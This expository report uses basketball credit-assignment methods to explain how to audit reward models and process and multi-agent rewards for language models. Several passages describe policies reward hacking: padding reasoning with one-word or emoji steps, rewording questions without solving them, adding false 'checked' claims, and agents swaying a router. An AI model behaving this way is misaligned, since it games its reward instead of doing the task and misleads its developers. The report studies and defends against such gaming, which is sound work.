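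Whole lineups are harder to rate than individual players because most play together so little. In 2023–24, the average lineup played only about 17 possessions on offense and 17 on defense. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, start each lineup's rating at the sum of its players' ratings from the previous season and adjust it as the lineup's results accumulate. This helped most for lineups that had seldom played. For lineups that had never played before, the error was about 5% lower than when predicting the league average. Petridis and Pelechrinis equate a 1.5% improvement with about 3.4 points over a game, which is too generous because errors on separate possessions partly cancel out. Still, adding up the individual estimates gives a sensible first guess for a new combination of players or features.

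### Where production and impact part

Analysts can compare each player's estimated contribution with his credit in the box score. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (Deshpande and Jensen, 2016) uses a regression like Rosenbaum's but replaces the scoring margin with the change in the home team's chance of winning. That chance falls from 72% to 56% when the home team loses a five-point lead in the last minute before half-time, but stays at 100% when a 30-point lead shrinks to 25 in the last minute of the game. The regression therefore gives a player almost no credit for statistics he collects after a game is decided.

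They compared their impact scores with the Player Efficiency Rating (PER), which combines a player's box-score statistics into one per-minute figure. The most extreme case was DeAndre Liggins, who played 84 seconds all season. He came on when his team already had a 96.7% chance of winning, made his only shot and got a rebound. His PER was 129, against a league average of 15, while his impact score was close to zero.

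Across the league, impact scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with PER. Brook Lopez and Kyrie Irving ranked ninth and twenty-ninth by PER but had middling impact scores. Iman Shumpert was in the bottom quarter by PER but near the top on impact. In this report, discordance means the gap between a player's rank by credited score and his rank by estimated contribution, and it was large for all three players.

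Discordance alone is not evidence of padding. Deshpande and Jensen suggest that coaches may have used Lopez and Irving at the wrong moments. Shumpert was known for his defense, and the box score doesn't record most of it. The ranks are also very uncertain. When Deshpande and Jensen ranked all 488 players by estimated effect, the 95% interval for LeBron James's rank ran from 3rd to 317th, so a gap of a hundred places could easily be noise. Their impact score divides the estimated effect by its uncertainty, so a player with a modest effect can rank highly if the uncertainty is small.

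Omidiran made the comparison in points instead of ranks, subtracting the rating that the box score predicted from each player's estimated rating. Goran Dragic headed the list of overrated players, with a rating of −2.1 against a prediction of −0.5, and Monta Ellis and Al Jefferson were also on it. Keyon Dooling was the most underrated, at 1.4 against −0.4. The method pulls the ratings towards the predictions, so the real gaps may be larger. That pull helps when forecasting games, but an auditor shouldn't copy it, because pulling a feature's estimated value towards the credit it gets from the reward model would hide the padding that the auditor is looking for.

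Some statistics track impact much better than others. Rosenbaum found that players with one more assist per 40 minutes had ratings 1.14 points higher, and those with one more offensive rebound had ratings 0.78 higher. For a defensive rebound the difference was only 0.11, perhaps because a teammate would often have caught the ball anyway. These figures compare players and don't measure the effect of a single play, but they suggest that players can pad their defensive rebounds without helping the team much. Fearnhead and Taylor (2011), in *On Estimating the Ability of NBA Players*, rated attack and defence separately. Box-score statistics explained 41% of the variation in their attacking ratings but only 3% in their defensive ratings, which shows that recorded events can miss nearly all of an important skill.

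### Treating features as players

To apply the method to two checkpoints, the auditor pairs their answers to the same prompts and measures each feature in both answers. The first regression explains the difference in reward:

rB − rA = b₀ + Σ bₖ(fₖB − fₖA) + error

Here fₖA and fₖB are the amounts of feature k in the two answers. A closing summary counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and length can be measured in hundreds of words. Comparing answers to the same prompt serves the same purpose as accounting for opponents in basketball, because a difficult prompt affects both answers.

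The second regression uses the same feature differences to explain the raters' choices:

log-odds of preferring B = c₀ + Σ cₖ(fₖB − fₖA)

Each choice is either A or B, so this is a logistic regression. *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (2012) uses a similar model and shrinks players' estimated effects on the log-odds towards zero. In the audit, bₖ is the credit that the reward model gives to a feature, and cₖ is the feature's estimated contribution to real preferences. If the reward is calibrated, bₖ and cₖ should be about equal. If bₖ is much larger, the feature is a candidate for padding.

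These estimates require a record of each lineup. For NBA seasons before the league kept detailed play-by-play records, Jacobs reconstructed the lineups by watching 2,179 games on video and logging each substitution by hand. A language model can label features in thousands of answers far more quickly, but a person should check a sample of the labels, because mislabelling a feature usually makes its estimated effect too small.

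The features must also vary separately. If B adds a summary to every long answer and to no short one, the regression can hardly separate the effect of summaries from that of length, just as it couldn't separate P from Q. When two features have a correlation of 0.95, the auditor needs about ten times as many comparisons to estimate either effect as precisely as if they were unrelated. Sampling several answers to each prompt may produce some long answers without summaries. If it doesn't, the auditor can edit answers to create them.

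Ridge regression can mislead an auditor who compares the two sets of estimates. Rewards are easy to collect, so the first regression can use tens of thousands of answers, and the penalty will hardly change its results. The second may have only 1,000 comparisons, and the same penalty could shrink its estimates considerably. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 1.4 in both regressions, but shrinkage cuts the raters' estimate by 40%, as it did for P. The reward model would then seem to overvalue a feature it had weighted correctly. With only a few features and 1,000 comparisons, the auditor can usually omit the penalty.

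### Length control and style control

Evaluators of language models began using this kind of adjustment on public leaderboards in 2024. AlpacaEval asks a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the judge tended to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then set the length difference to zero and reported the predicted win rate.

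When the baseline model was told to be more concise or more verbose, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Chatbot Arena's voters have preferences about style too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings:

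log-odds of A winning = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ γₖzₖ

Each z is a scaled difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. With these terms included, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the site added a control for emoji and emotional tone and made the style-controlled ranking its default.

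Other researchers have applied the idea to reward models. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of length, and discards that output before training the policy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead takes a finished reward model, estimates how its reward tends to change with length, and subtracts that trend. This raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by an average of about three percentage points across 33 reward models.

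All of these corrections estimate how style affects the score, then remove that effect. But a judge or voter may be right to prefer longer answers, so an auditor also has to compare the credit given for length with length's effect on a separate outcome.

### How the estimates can mislead

A feature can get credit for an effect that something else causes. Terner and Franks give an example from more than 115,000 basketball shots. In the raw figures, players were slightly more likely to score with a defender close to them. But defenders stand closest near the basket, where shots are easiest. Within each area of the court, a closer defender made a shot less likely to go in.

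The same thing can happen with closing summaries. Suppose raters don't care about summaries, but the policy is more likely to add one when it has solved the problem. If 70% of answers with summaries are correct and 30% of those without are, and a correct answer is worth 1.4 in log-odds, then leaving correctness out of the regression makes a summary seem to be worth roughly 1.4 × 0.40 = 0.56. Including correctness fixes this only if the auditor can measure it well. Otherwise, the regression still credits summaries with some of the value of correct answers.

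Other features are valuable in themselves. An answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the user needs. If the auditor lists length but not the warning, the estimate for length includes the warning's value, and correcting for length then penalises the policy for being useful. Listing both solves that problem, but the estimate for length then describes only extra words that don't contain a warning. Both estimates are valid, but the auditor should say which one is being reported.

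The estimates from human ratings also depend on the raters' judgment. If hurried raters score closing summaries as highly as the reward model does, the two regressions will give similar estimates and the padding will be mistaken for value. For prompts that have a right answer, repeating the second regression with task success as the outcome is a useful check.

The hardest problem is a feature that nobody thought to include in the regression. When Meta's tuned version of Llama 4 ranked second on Chatbot Arena, controlling for length and formatting lowered it only to fifth. The controls at the time didn't cover emoji or enthusiasm, which voters may well have rewarded. An auditor can look for missing features by reading the answers whose rewards the regression predicts worst.

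The constant b₀ helps somewhat because it collects any average gain that the listed features don't explain. But it can still be zero when an important feature is missing, because the other features may have absorbed that feature's effect. The parts always add up to the total gain in least squares with a constant, so their sum is no reassurance either. A better test, from Sill, is to fit the regression on some prompts and predict the rewards on others.

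### Splitting checkpoint B's gain

In the invented audit, the auditor lists three features: whether the answer ends with a summary, how long it is and whether it is correct. Compared with A, B adds a closing summary to 40 percentage points more of its answers, writes 200 more words on average and gets 10 percentage points more of its answers right. Multiplying each change by the estimates from the two regressions gives the following:

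| Feature | Change from A to B | Reward per unit | Reward gain | Outcome per unit | Outcome gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | +0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Length, in hundreds of words | +2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Correct answer | +0.10 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | | 0.08 |

The outcome gain of 0.08 in log-odds corresponds to the 52% win rate observed with the raters. Only the 0.14 from correct answers, less than a fifth of the reward gain, reflects real value. The reward model scores correctness accurately, so it still has some use, but it wrongly rewards summaries that the raters ignore and extra words that they slightly dislike.

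The reward model overvalues summaries and length by the same amount, 0.36, although summaries produce the larger reward gain. For length, the model adds 0.30 where the raters took away 0.06. Discordance points to the same two features, but less clearly. Summaries drop from first by reward to second by outcome, length drops from second to third, and correctness rises from third to first. With so few features, the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the ranks.

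The outcome column is much less certain than the reward column. When win rates are near 50%, the standard error of a feature's estimated effect on the raters is roughly

1/√(0.25 × N × v)

where N is the number of comparisons and v is the variance of the feature difference that the other features don't explain. With 1,000 comparisons and a variance of 0.4 for summaries, the standard error is 0.10. The 95% interval for the value of a summary therefore runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. That easily rules out the reward model's 0.9, but the raters could still like summaries a little. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 16,000 comparisons.

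The small penalty for length, 0.03 per 100 words, could be noise, so the auditor shouldn't tell the developer that shorter answers would win more votes. The comparisons support only the conclusion that the extra words were worth far less than the 0.30 they received.

The auditor can also run the first regression on the second reward model, which gave B a lead of only 0.3. If that model rewards summaries much less, summaries probably account for much of the 0.5 that was specific to the original. If both models reward length, length may explain some of the excess they share. An unlisted habit that often accompanies summaries, such as a reassuring last line, could still be responsible for part of the 0.9. Deleting the summaries from B's answers and scoring them again would help test this.

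## Dividing credit for a shared result

Regression on lineups gives each player or feature its own value and adds the values up. Some credit is harder to divide because one member of a group can take it from another. For example, a missed shot produces only one rebound. The player who catches it helps the team if an opponent would otherwise have caught it, but changes only the teammates' individual statistics if a teammate would have. Rewards for the separate steps of a solution, or for separate agents working together, can also go to activity that adds nothing to the shared result.

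### Rebounds taken from teammates

Kiriazis, Genest and Leblanc (2024), in *A Bayesian two-stage framework for lineup-independent assessment of individual rebounding ability*, gave stat padding a formal reading. They split a player's rebound rate into two chances:

chance that he gets the rebound = chance that his team gets it × chance that he takes it if his team does

A player who gets 24% of the available rebounds might belong to a lineup that gets 80% of them and take 30% of the lineup's share, or to one that gets 60% and take 40%. His rate is the same either way, but the team would much prefer to get 80%.

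A player who holds an opponent away from the ball so that a teammate can catch it improves the team's chance of getting the ball but reduces his own share. If he leaves his opponent to chase the ball himself, his share goes up, but so does the risk that the opponent gets it. In this reading, a stat padder has a high individual rate but does little for the team's chance.

The team's chance comes from a logistic regression that resembles RAPM, with a yes-or-no result in place of the scoring margin:

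log-odds that the defence gets the rebound = α + (sum of the five defenders' β) − (sum of the five attackers' β)

Each player has one β for defence and another for offence. A second model gives the chance that player i takes a rebound his team has won:

exp(γᵢ) / (1 + exp(γ₁) + … + exp(γ₅))

The 1 stands for balls that go out of bounds, which scorekeepers credit to the team rather than a player. γ is easier to estimate than β because the play-by-play lists who caught the ball, but no one records who made the catch possible.

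Kiriazis and colleagues fitted both models to the 2020–21 NBA season. They compared individual rebound rates with β using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of players in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Tau was 0.51 on defence and 0.41 on offence. So if you picked two players at random, the one with the higher rebound rate would also have the higher estimated contribution about 75% of the time on defence and about 70% of the time on offence.

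Andre Drummond had the league's highest defensive rebound rate, 33.6%, and the highest defensive γ. He also had a reputation for collecting uncontested rebounds, which the model partly supports, since his β is low for someone who takes so many. Steven Adams had the opposite reputation, for letting teammates collect the ball, and the model rates him as undervalued. A high total can still reflect a real contribution, as with Jonas Valanciunas, who ranked second for defensive γ and first for defensive β.

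Russell Westbrook's discordance on defence was 125.5, so he ranked about 125 places higher for taking his team's rebounds than for helping his team win them. This is better evidence about the value of his rebounds than the timing of his triple-doubles is, but it doesn't show that he was chasing statistics. Ball handlers in general also appeared overvalued. Teams may let them take easy rebounds to start an attack sooner, or ball handlers may guard opponents who stay far from the basket. Westbrook's discordance was also well below the largest, R.J. Hampton's 279.

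### Replacing Vanderbilt with Gobert

Suppose the Minnesota Timberwolves wanted more defensive rebounds after that season and considered replacing Jarred Vanderbilt, whose rate was 21.1%, with Rudy Gobert, whose rate was 28.8%. The team's chance of getting a defensive rebound depends on β, which is 0.125 for Vanderbilt and 0.284 for Gobert, so the swap adds 0.159 to the log-odds. The lineup's predicted defensive rebound rate rises from 72.8% to 75.9%, a gain of 3.1 percentage points, compared with the 7.7-point difference between the two players' own rates.

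Under the second model's published estimates, Gobert would take about 25.7% of opponents' misses in this lineup, compared with about 20.1% for Vanderbilt. Of those 5.6 extra rebounds per 100 misses, about 3 would come from the opponents and nearly all the others from teammates, including one from Karl-Anthony Towns, whose predicted rate falls from 21.3% to 20.2%. Anyone judging the move by Gobert's and Towns's individual rates would see both players decline, even though the team improved. Minnesota acquired Gobert a year later, and both players' rates fell by similar amounts.

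The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimates of β have an average standard deviation of 0.064. If that applies to both players and the errors in their estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between their β values runs from about −0.02 to 0.34.

### Where the rebound model may go wrong

The model's priors make padding harder to find. Because the effects of players who share the court are difficult to separate, Kiriazis and colleagues gave each player's β a normal prior centred on his individual rebound rate. They reasoned that a player who takes 13% of offensive rebounds almost certainly helps more than one who takes 0.3%. Like Omidiran's use of the box score, these priors suit forecasting but pull the estimated contribution towards the credited score, so the correlations of 0.51 and 0.41 would probably be lower without them.

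They also tested the method on simulated seasons, in which each player's ability to take rebounds was an exact multiple of his contribution to the team. The simulation therefore contained no stat padders, so it could not show whether the model would find one.

The model's predictions for about 25,000 missed shots in the following season were reasonable but imperfect. A standard test of fit rejected the model at the 5% level when the shots were sorted into ten groups, but not when they were sorted into twenty. The model was about as accurate for new lineups as for those that had played together the year before, which suggests that it had not simply memorised lineups.

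A recording rule causes a different error. When a defender blocks a shot out of bounds, the attackers usually keep the ball and the NBA records an offensive rebound for their team. Good shot blockers therefore seem to lose rebounds for their team, while players whose shots are often blocked seem to gain them. Gobert is a good shot blocker with a surprisingly low β, so the model may understate what Minnesota would have gained. A flaw in how the outcome is recorded can make a valuable contribution look like padding, and collecting more data would not correct it.

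### Credit for changing the expected score

A possession can include many passes and dribbles before anyone shoots. In *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes* (2014), Cervone and colleagues proposed valuing these actions with expected possession value (EPV), the average number of points the team would score by the end of the possession, given what the players and ball are doing now. They estimated it from tracking data, with one part of the model for continuous movement and another for events such as shots and turnovers. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a later alternative that predicts the chance of a shot, foul or turnover and combines those chances with the value of each.

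An action's credit is the change it makes in expected points. In a hypothetical example, a possession is worth 1.0 points when a guard gets the ball. He draws two defenders and passes to an open teammate, which raises the value to 1.3, and the teammate makes a three-point shot. The guard earns 0.3 and the shooter 1.7. If the shot misses and the opponents get the rebound, the shooter loses 1.3, but the guard still earns 0.3. In a box score, he would get an assist only if the shot went in.

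The changes in expected score always add up to the points scored minus the expected score at the start. Five more passes that leave the expected score at 1.3 would add nothing to anyone's total. Terner and Franks explain that analysts compare players by taking the expected score when a player gives up the ball and subtracting what it would be for a league-average player receiving the ball in the same situation. A player therefore gets no credit just for receiving the ball in a good position.

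### Paying for reasoning steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. An ordinary reward model scores the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.2 for every step it accepts. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.0. If the policy splits the same reasoning into 15 acceptable steps, it earns 3.0 without changing its chance of success.

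In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed a policy doing this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A reward for correct final answers raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a process reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and then fell further. The policy had learned to add steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave some unnecessary steps high scores, and even a step that scored only 0.12 added to the total, which reached 146 for one solution.

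Length penalties were unreliable. In tests on artificial solutions, repetition could still receive a higher reward than the correct solution. Two other changes worked better. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the total. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so the total depends only on the first step's score, however many steps follow. Accuracy was 30.3% with the cap, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with both. On this model, the changes mostly recovered lost accuracy, since the best result was less than one percentage point above training on correct answers alone.

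The basketball solution is to pay for progress. Let p₀ be the chance of eventually reaching the right answer before the first step, and pₜ the chance after step t. If each step earns pₜ − pₜ₋₁, the total for n steps is

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀

The sum telescopes, meaning that every intermediate value cancels. A solution that starts with a 30% chance of success and ends at 100% earns a total of 0.7, whether it takes five steps or 15.

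Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, tested this with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They had a separate model, the prover, finish the solution many times from each point to estimate the chance of success there. They then trained a verifier to predict how each step would change the prover's success rate. Adding the verifier's prediction to the reward for final answers improved accuracy by more than 7%, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy reached with the final-answer reward alone.

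A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere and a weak one fails from almost anywhere, so hardly any step changes either one's chances. The smaller model was the best prover for both policies. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to reword the question without solving it. If the prover succeeds 95% of the time, each rewording earns 0.95 under that rule, but nothing if the reward is for the change.

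### Newer results on progress rewards

The same principle now appears in training for long computer tasks. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 tasks, such as repairing a damaged sales database, from hidden records of the correct result. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with the hidden record and calculates its progress Φ, from 0 to 1. The agent's reward for the whole attempt is

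1 if it passes + 0.25 × (final Φ)

The second term is the sum of the changes in Φ, so a policy gains nothing by breaking something and repairing it. A pass is worth 1.25 and a failed attempt at most 0.25. Progress rewards are useful here because success is rare. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then can't distinguish them.

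Hu and colleagues compared three rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Mean score | Tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Passing and level of progress | 0.29 | 6% |
| Passing and change in progress | 0.29 | 11% |

Rewarding the level rather than the change produced longer attempts, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. But the evidence for rewarding change is weak. The gap between 6% and 11% appears to be one task out of 18, the mean scores are equal, and the two versions also differed in how they passed credit back to earlier turns.

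*COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, reports a related problem. In early trials, a reward equal to the share of tests passed led models to keep producing partly correct programs. The final version rewards correctness in stages and adds a small reward for improving on the best earlier program. If the share of tests passed goes from 60% to 40% and back to 60%, rewards based on the change from one turn to the next would cancel out, but this rule penalizes the drop and gives no reward for the recovery.

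Another approach values a solution by its worst step. In the example with 0.2 per step, splitting a step leaves the minimum at 0.2. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step rewards made training collapse almost immediately, whereas using the minimum gave results comparable to rewarding correct answers. Some policies still exploited the reward by discussing a problem without solving it, or by squeezing an answer into one step. For one base model, the best version was also trained with correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems.

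### When the estimate of progress is wrong

A telescoping reward stops a policy from gaining reward just by adding steps, but the policy can still gain by inflating the estimated chance of success, which usually comes from another learned model. Suppose a solution's true chance of being right stays at 0.6, but a sentence claiming that the result was checked raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9. The sentence adds 0.3 to the reward without improving the answer. The total reward can't exceed 1 − p₀, so the policy can't keep gaining this way indefinitely, but training will still favour the sentence.

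If someone can check the answer, the developer can replace the last estimate with the actual result, 1 or 0. The total is then the result minus the initial estimate, and any overestimate along the way cancels out. EPV works the same way, since its value at the end of a possession is the number of points scored. Most chat answers have no result to check, so an overestimate at the end stays in the reward. Hu and colleagues use hidden records instead of a learned estimate, but this works only for tasks whose correct result somebody has specified in advance.

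According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a progress reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it follows a particular formula, with a matching discount for later steps. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which solution the policy produces. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. An auditor should therefore check the total for a whole solution as well as whether each step's score seems reasonable. A quick test is to split each step of some finished solutions in two and see whether the total goes up.

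### Paying a team of agents

Developers also combine several models, or several copies of one model, into teams of agents. Giving every agent the team's reward lets an idle agent share in the others' success. A difference reward instead pays an agent for the difference it makes:

team's reward − team's reward with this agent's action replaced by a default

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives an early version of this formula. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents repeatedly chose which night to visit a bar that could become too crowded. They eventually found the best arrangement with either reward, but with the shared reward they took 1,250 simulated weeks in one version and 6,500 in another, 5 times and more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. They learned more slowly with the shared reward because each agent's reward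 also depended on what all the others did.

Some teams use a router, a program that picks one agent's answer to give to the user. Rewarding only the selected agent is like crediting a rebound to whoever catches it. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives an example in which the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus the expected reward from using agent 2 alone.

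| Who is correct | Agent 1's expected pay | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every case, agent 1's credit is its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2, much as Gobert's extra rebounds came partly from opponents and partly from teammates. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that training on this credit maximises an agent's own expected reward from being selected, which can conflict with improving the team. An agent could gain by making the router more likely to select its answers, even if another agent's answer was just as good.

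The shared reward doesn't have this bias. It pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise, so a contribution-based reward can help only by reducing the noise. In a test with nine agents solving maths problems, agents trained on their estimated contributions beat matched copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents there was no clear difference. The nine-agent test provides little evidence about the harm from rewarding only the selected agent, because its router chose at random and agents couldn't influence how often it selected them.

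### Rerunning the team with a different message

To calculate a difference reward, you need to know how the team would have done if one member had acted differently. Basketball analysts can only estimate this, but a developer can often run the team again. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) return to the moment when an agent wrote a message, substitute another message from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish. They repeat this several times and compare the average results.

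Chen and colleagues tried this method on a pair of agents, one that plans a solution to a maths problem and one that carries it out. When they ranked the messages using four reruns for each, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 separate reruns. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained on the same data to predict the messages' values. When they used the reruns to train the pair, its accuracy on one maths benchmark reached 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for the better of two alternative methods.

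Replacing an agent's message with another is safer than deleting the agent. If the planner's message is missing, the second agent receives an input unlike any it normally sees, and the errors this causes count toward the planner's apparent value. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) identifies the same problem with removing one agent's notes before another writes the final report, because the score also reflects how well the writer performs without them.

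Reruns are exact only if the developer can restore everything that affects the later agents, including their memory and any tool results. They also require extra computation, which *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes as prohibitive for long outputs unless the comparisons can reuse existing samples. Small contributions are also hard to measure. When Chen and colleagues split the reruns for a team's opening message into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 for the pair of agents but only 0.01 for a chain of ten, mainly because the first message in the long chain made almost no difference to the result.

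*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts only six multi-agent papers out of 69, so the evidence is still limited. The maths experiments also based the team's reward on known correct answers. With a learned reward, even an exact difference reward would pass on the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates closing summaries, as it does in the invented audit, an agent that adds them raises the team's score and would get full credit for the padding.

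## Removing a feature and scoring the output again

Basketball analysts estimate what a player contributed by looking at minutes he spent on the bench or games he missed through injury, because they can't replay a game without him. An auditor can make the comparison directly, by deleting a feature from an answer and scoring what is left. In the invented audit, regression suggested that the reward model adds 0.9 for a closing summary, although raters are indifferent to it. The auditor can test that estimate by deleting the summary and scoring the answer again.

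### A team without one of its players

An on/off comparison subtracts a team's results with a player on the bench from its results with him on court. Basketball Reference's table for Nenê, a Denver big man, covers 2,754 minutes with him and 1,202 without him. Denver got 74.3% of the available defensive rebounds when he played and 68.1% when he sat. It got 25.2% of the offensive rebounds with him and 28.3% without him. Cleaning the Glass, in *Player: On/Off Stats*, reports that Denver's later teams also rebounded far better on defense with Nikola Jokić on court, while their scoring from free throws hardly changed.

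Like plus-minus, these differences depend on teammates. They also depend on the backup, since a good one makes the starter look less valuable. Small samples also make them unreliable. CHGO, a Chicago sports site, gives the example of Zach Edey, who played only 284 minutes in a season for Memphis. The team outscored opponents by 113 points in those minutes, or about 18 per 100 possessions. If the points from one possession have a standard deviation of about 1.2, luck alone gives that figure a 95% margin of roughly 13 points either way. The Ringer (2023) calls lineup ratings "notoriously unreliable" for the same reason, and describes a broadcast that celebrated a Lakers lineup for outscoring opponents by 20.6 points per 100 possessions.

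An injury allows a cleaner comparison because it usually removes a player for reasons unrelated to the score or the opponent, but this natural experiment is small. If a player misses 20 of 82 games, the difference between his team's average scoring margins with and without him has a 95% margin of error of more than 6 points, based on the 12.6-point error that Sill found when predicting games from home advantage alone. Sill assumed a standard deviation of about 3 for players' true ratings, so few players would stand out. The coach may also change tactics while the player is away.

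When a player is missing, somebody else takes his place, so his value depends on who that is. Analysts often compare players with replacement level, the standard of a player any team could sign cheaply at short notice. Suppose a center improves his team's margin by 1 point per 100 possessions compared with an average player, and a replacement-level center worsens it by 2. The center is worth 1 point above average but 3 above replacement. The same baseline applies to his statistics, because a replacement in the same spot would catch many of the same rebounds.

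### How to run the test

An auditor can make a counterfactual edit by changing one feature of an output while keeping the prompt, the facts and the rest of the wording fixed. Testing the edit's effect requires only the reward model's scores, whereas some other detectors require access to a model's internal activations.

The auditor chooses a feature, preferably one that the regression has identified, and draws a random sample of checkpoint B's answers that contain it. The auditor then removes the feature from each answer and compares the two versions word by word to check that nothing else changed. The reward model scores both versions, and the average drop in score is the feature's contribution to the reward. The auditor applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair's drop to calculate the share of comparisons that the originals should win. Blinded raters then compare the two versions of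 each answer, shown in random order.

| | Raters prefer the original | Raters are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward falls** | The feature is useful and earns credit | The feature is padding |
| **Reward holds** | The reward model overlooks something useful | The feature matters to neither |

The sizes of the reward change and the rater preference matter, as well as their directions. If the reward falls by 0.9 and raters prefer the original only 55% of the time, the feature has some value, but the reward model greatly overvalues it. If raters prefer the edited version, the feature is making answers worse.

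A useful feature can earn no reward, just as Iman Shumpert's defense contributed little to his box score statistics. Training on that reward does nothing to preserve the feature and may replace it with something that scores better. An auditor who edits only high-reward features would never find it.

The auditor needs enough comparisons, since an even split in only 50 of them is still consistent with a 64% preference for the original.

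The auditor should also test edits that should change the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, using 100 pairs in each direction per dataset, and checks that the reward moves the right way. In the invented audit, the regression estimated that a correct answer adds 1.4 to the reward, so introducing a decisive error should lower the reward by about that much. If the reward barely drops, the reward model has a more serious problem than how it scores summaries.

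### Comparing reward models with raters

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran nearly the same test, but they strengthened features instead of removing them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. Four reward models scored the pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair.

Both the reward models and the raters strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models' preference for lists is therefore mostly legitimate, at least for these queries. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time, compared with 39.4% across all five features.

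Some of that disagreement is noise in the ratings. On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority of raters on 40.6% of pairs. When raters have no real preference, the majority vote of three is close to random, and even an unbiased reward model would disagree with it about half the time. An auditor should therefore compare how often each side prefers the feature before counting disagreements. By that measure, language models used as judges had a clearer problem with sycophancy, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

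### Rewriting an answer twice

A program can delete a closing summary, but removing jargon or a confident tone means rewriting sentences throughout the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect edits of this kind as intractable and uses a language model to approximate them. But a language model asked to change one thing usually makes other changes too, such as correcting the spelling.

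Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the answer twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, and the second puts it back. They then ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

one rewrite: effect = reward(original) − reward(feature removed)

RATE: effect = reward(feature restored) − reward(feature removed)

Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriter, so anything it does to every text should cancel out.

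Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature with no effect on the reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly show that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero.

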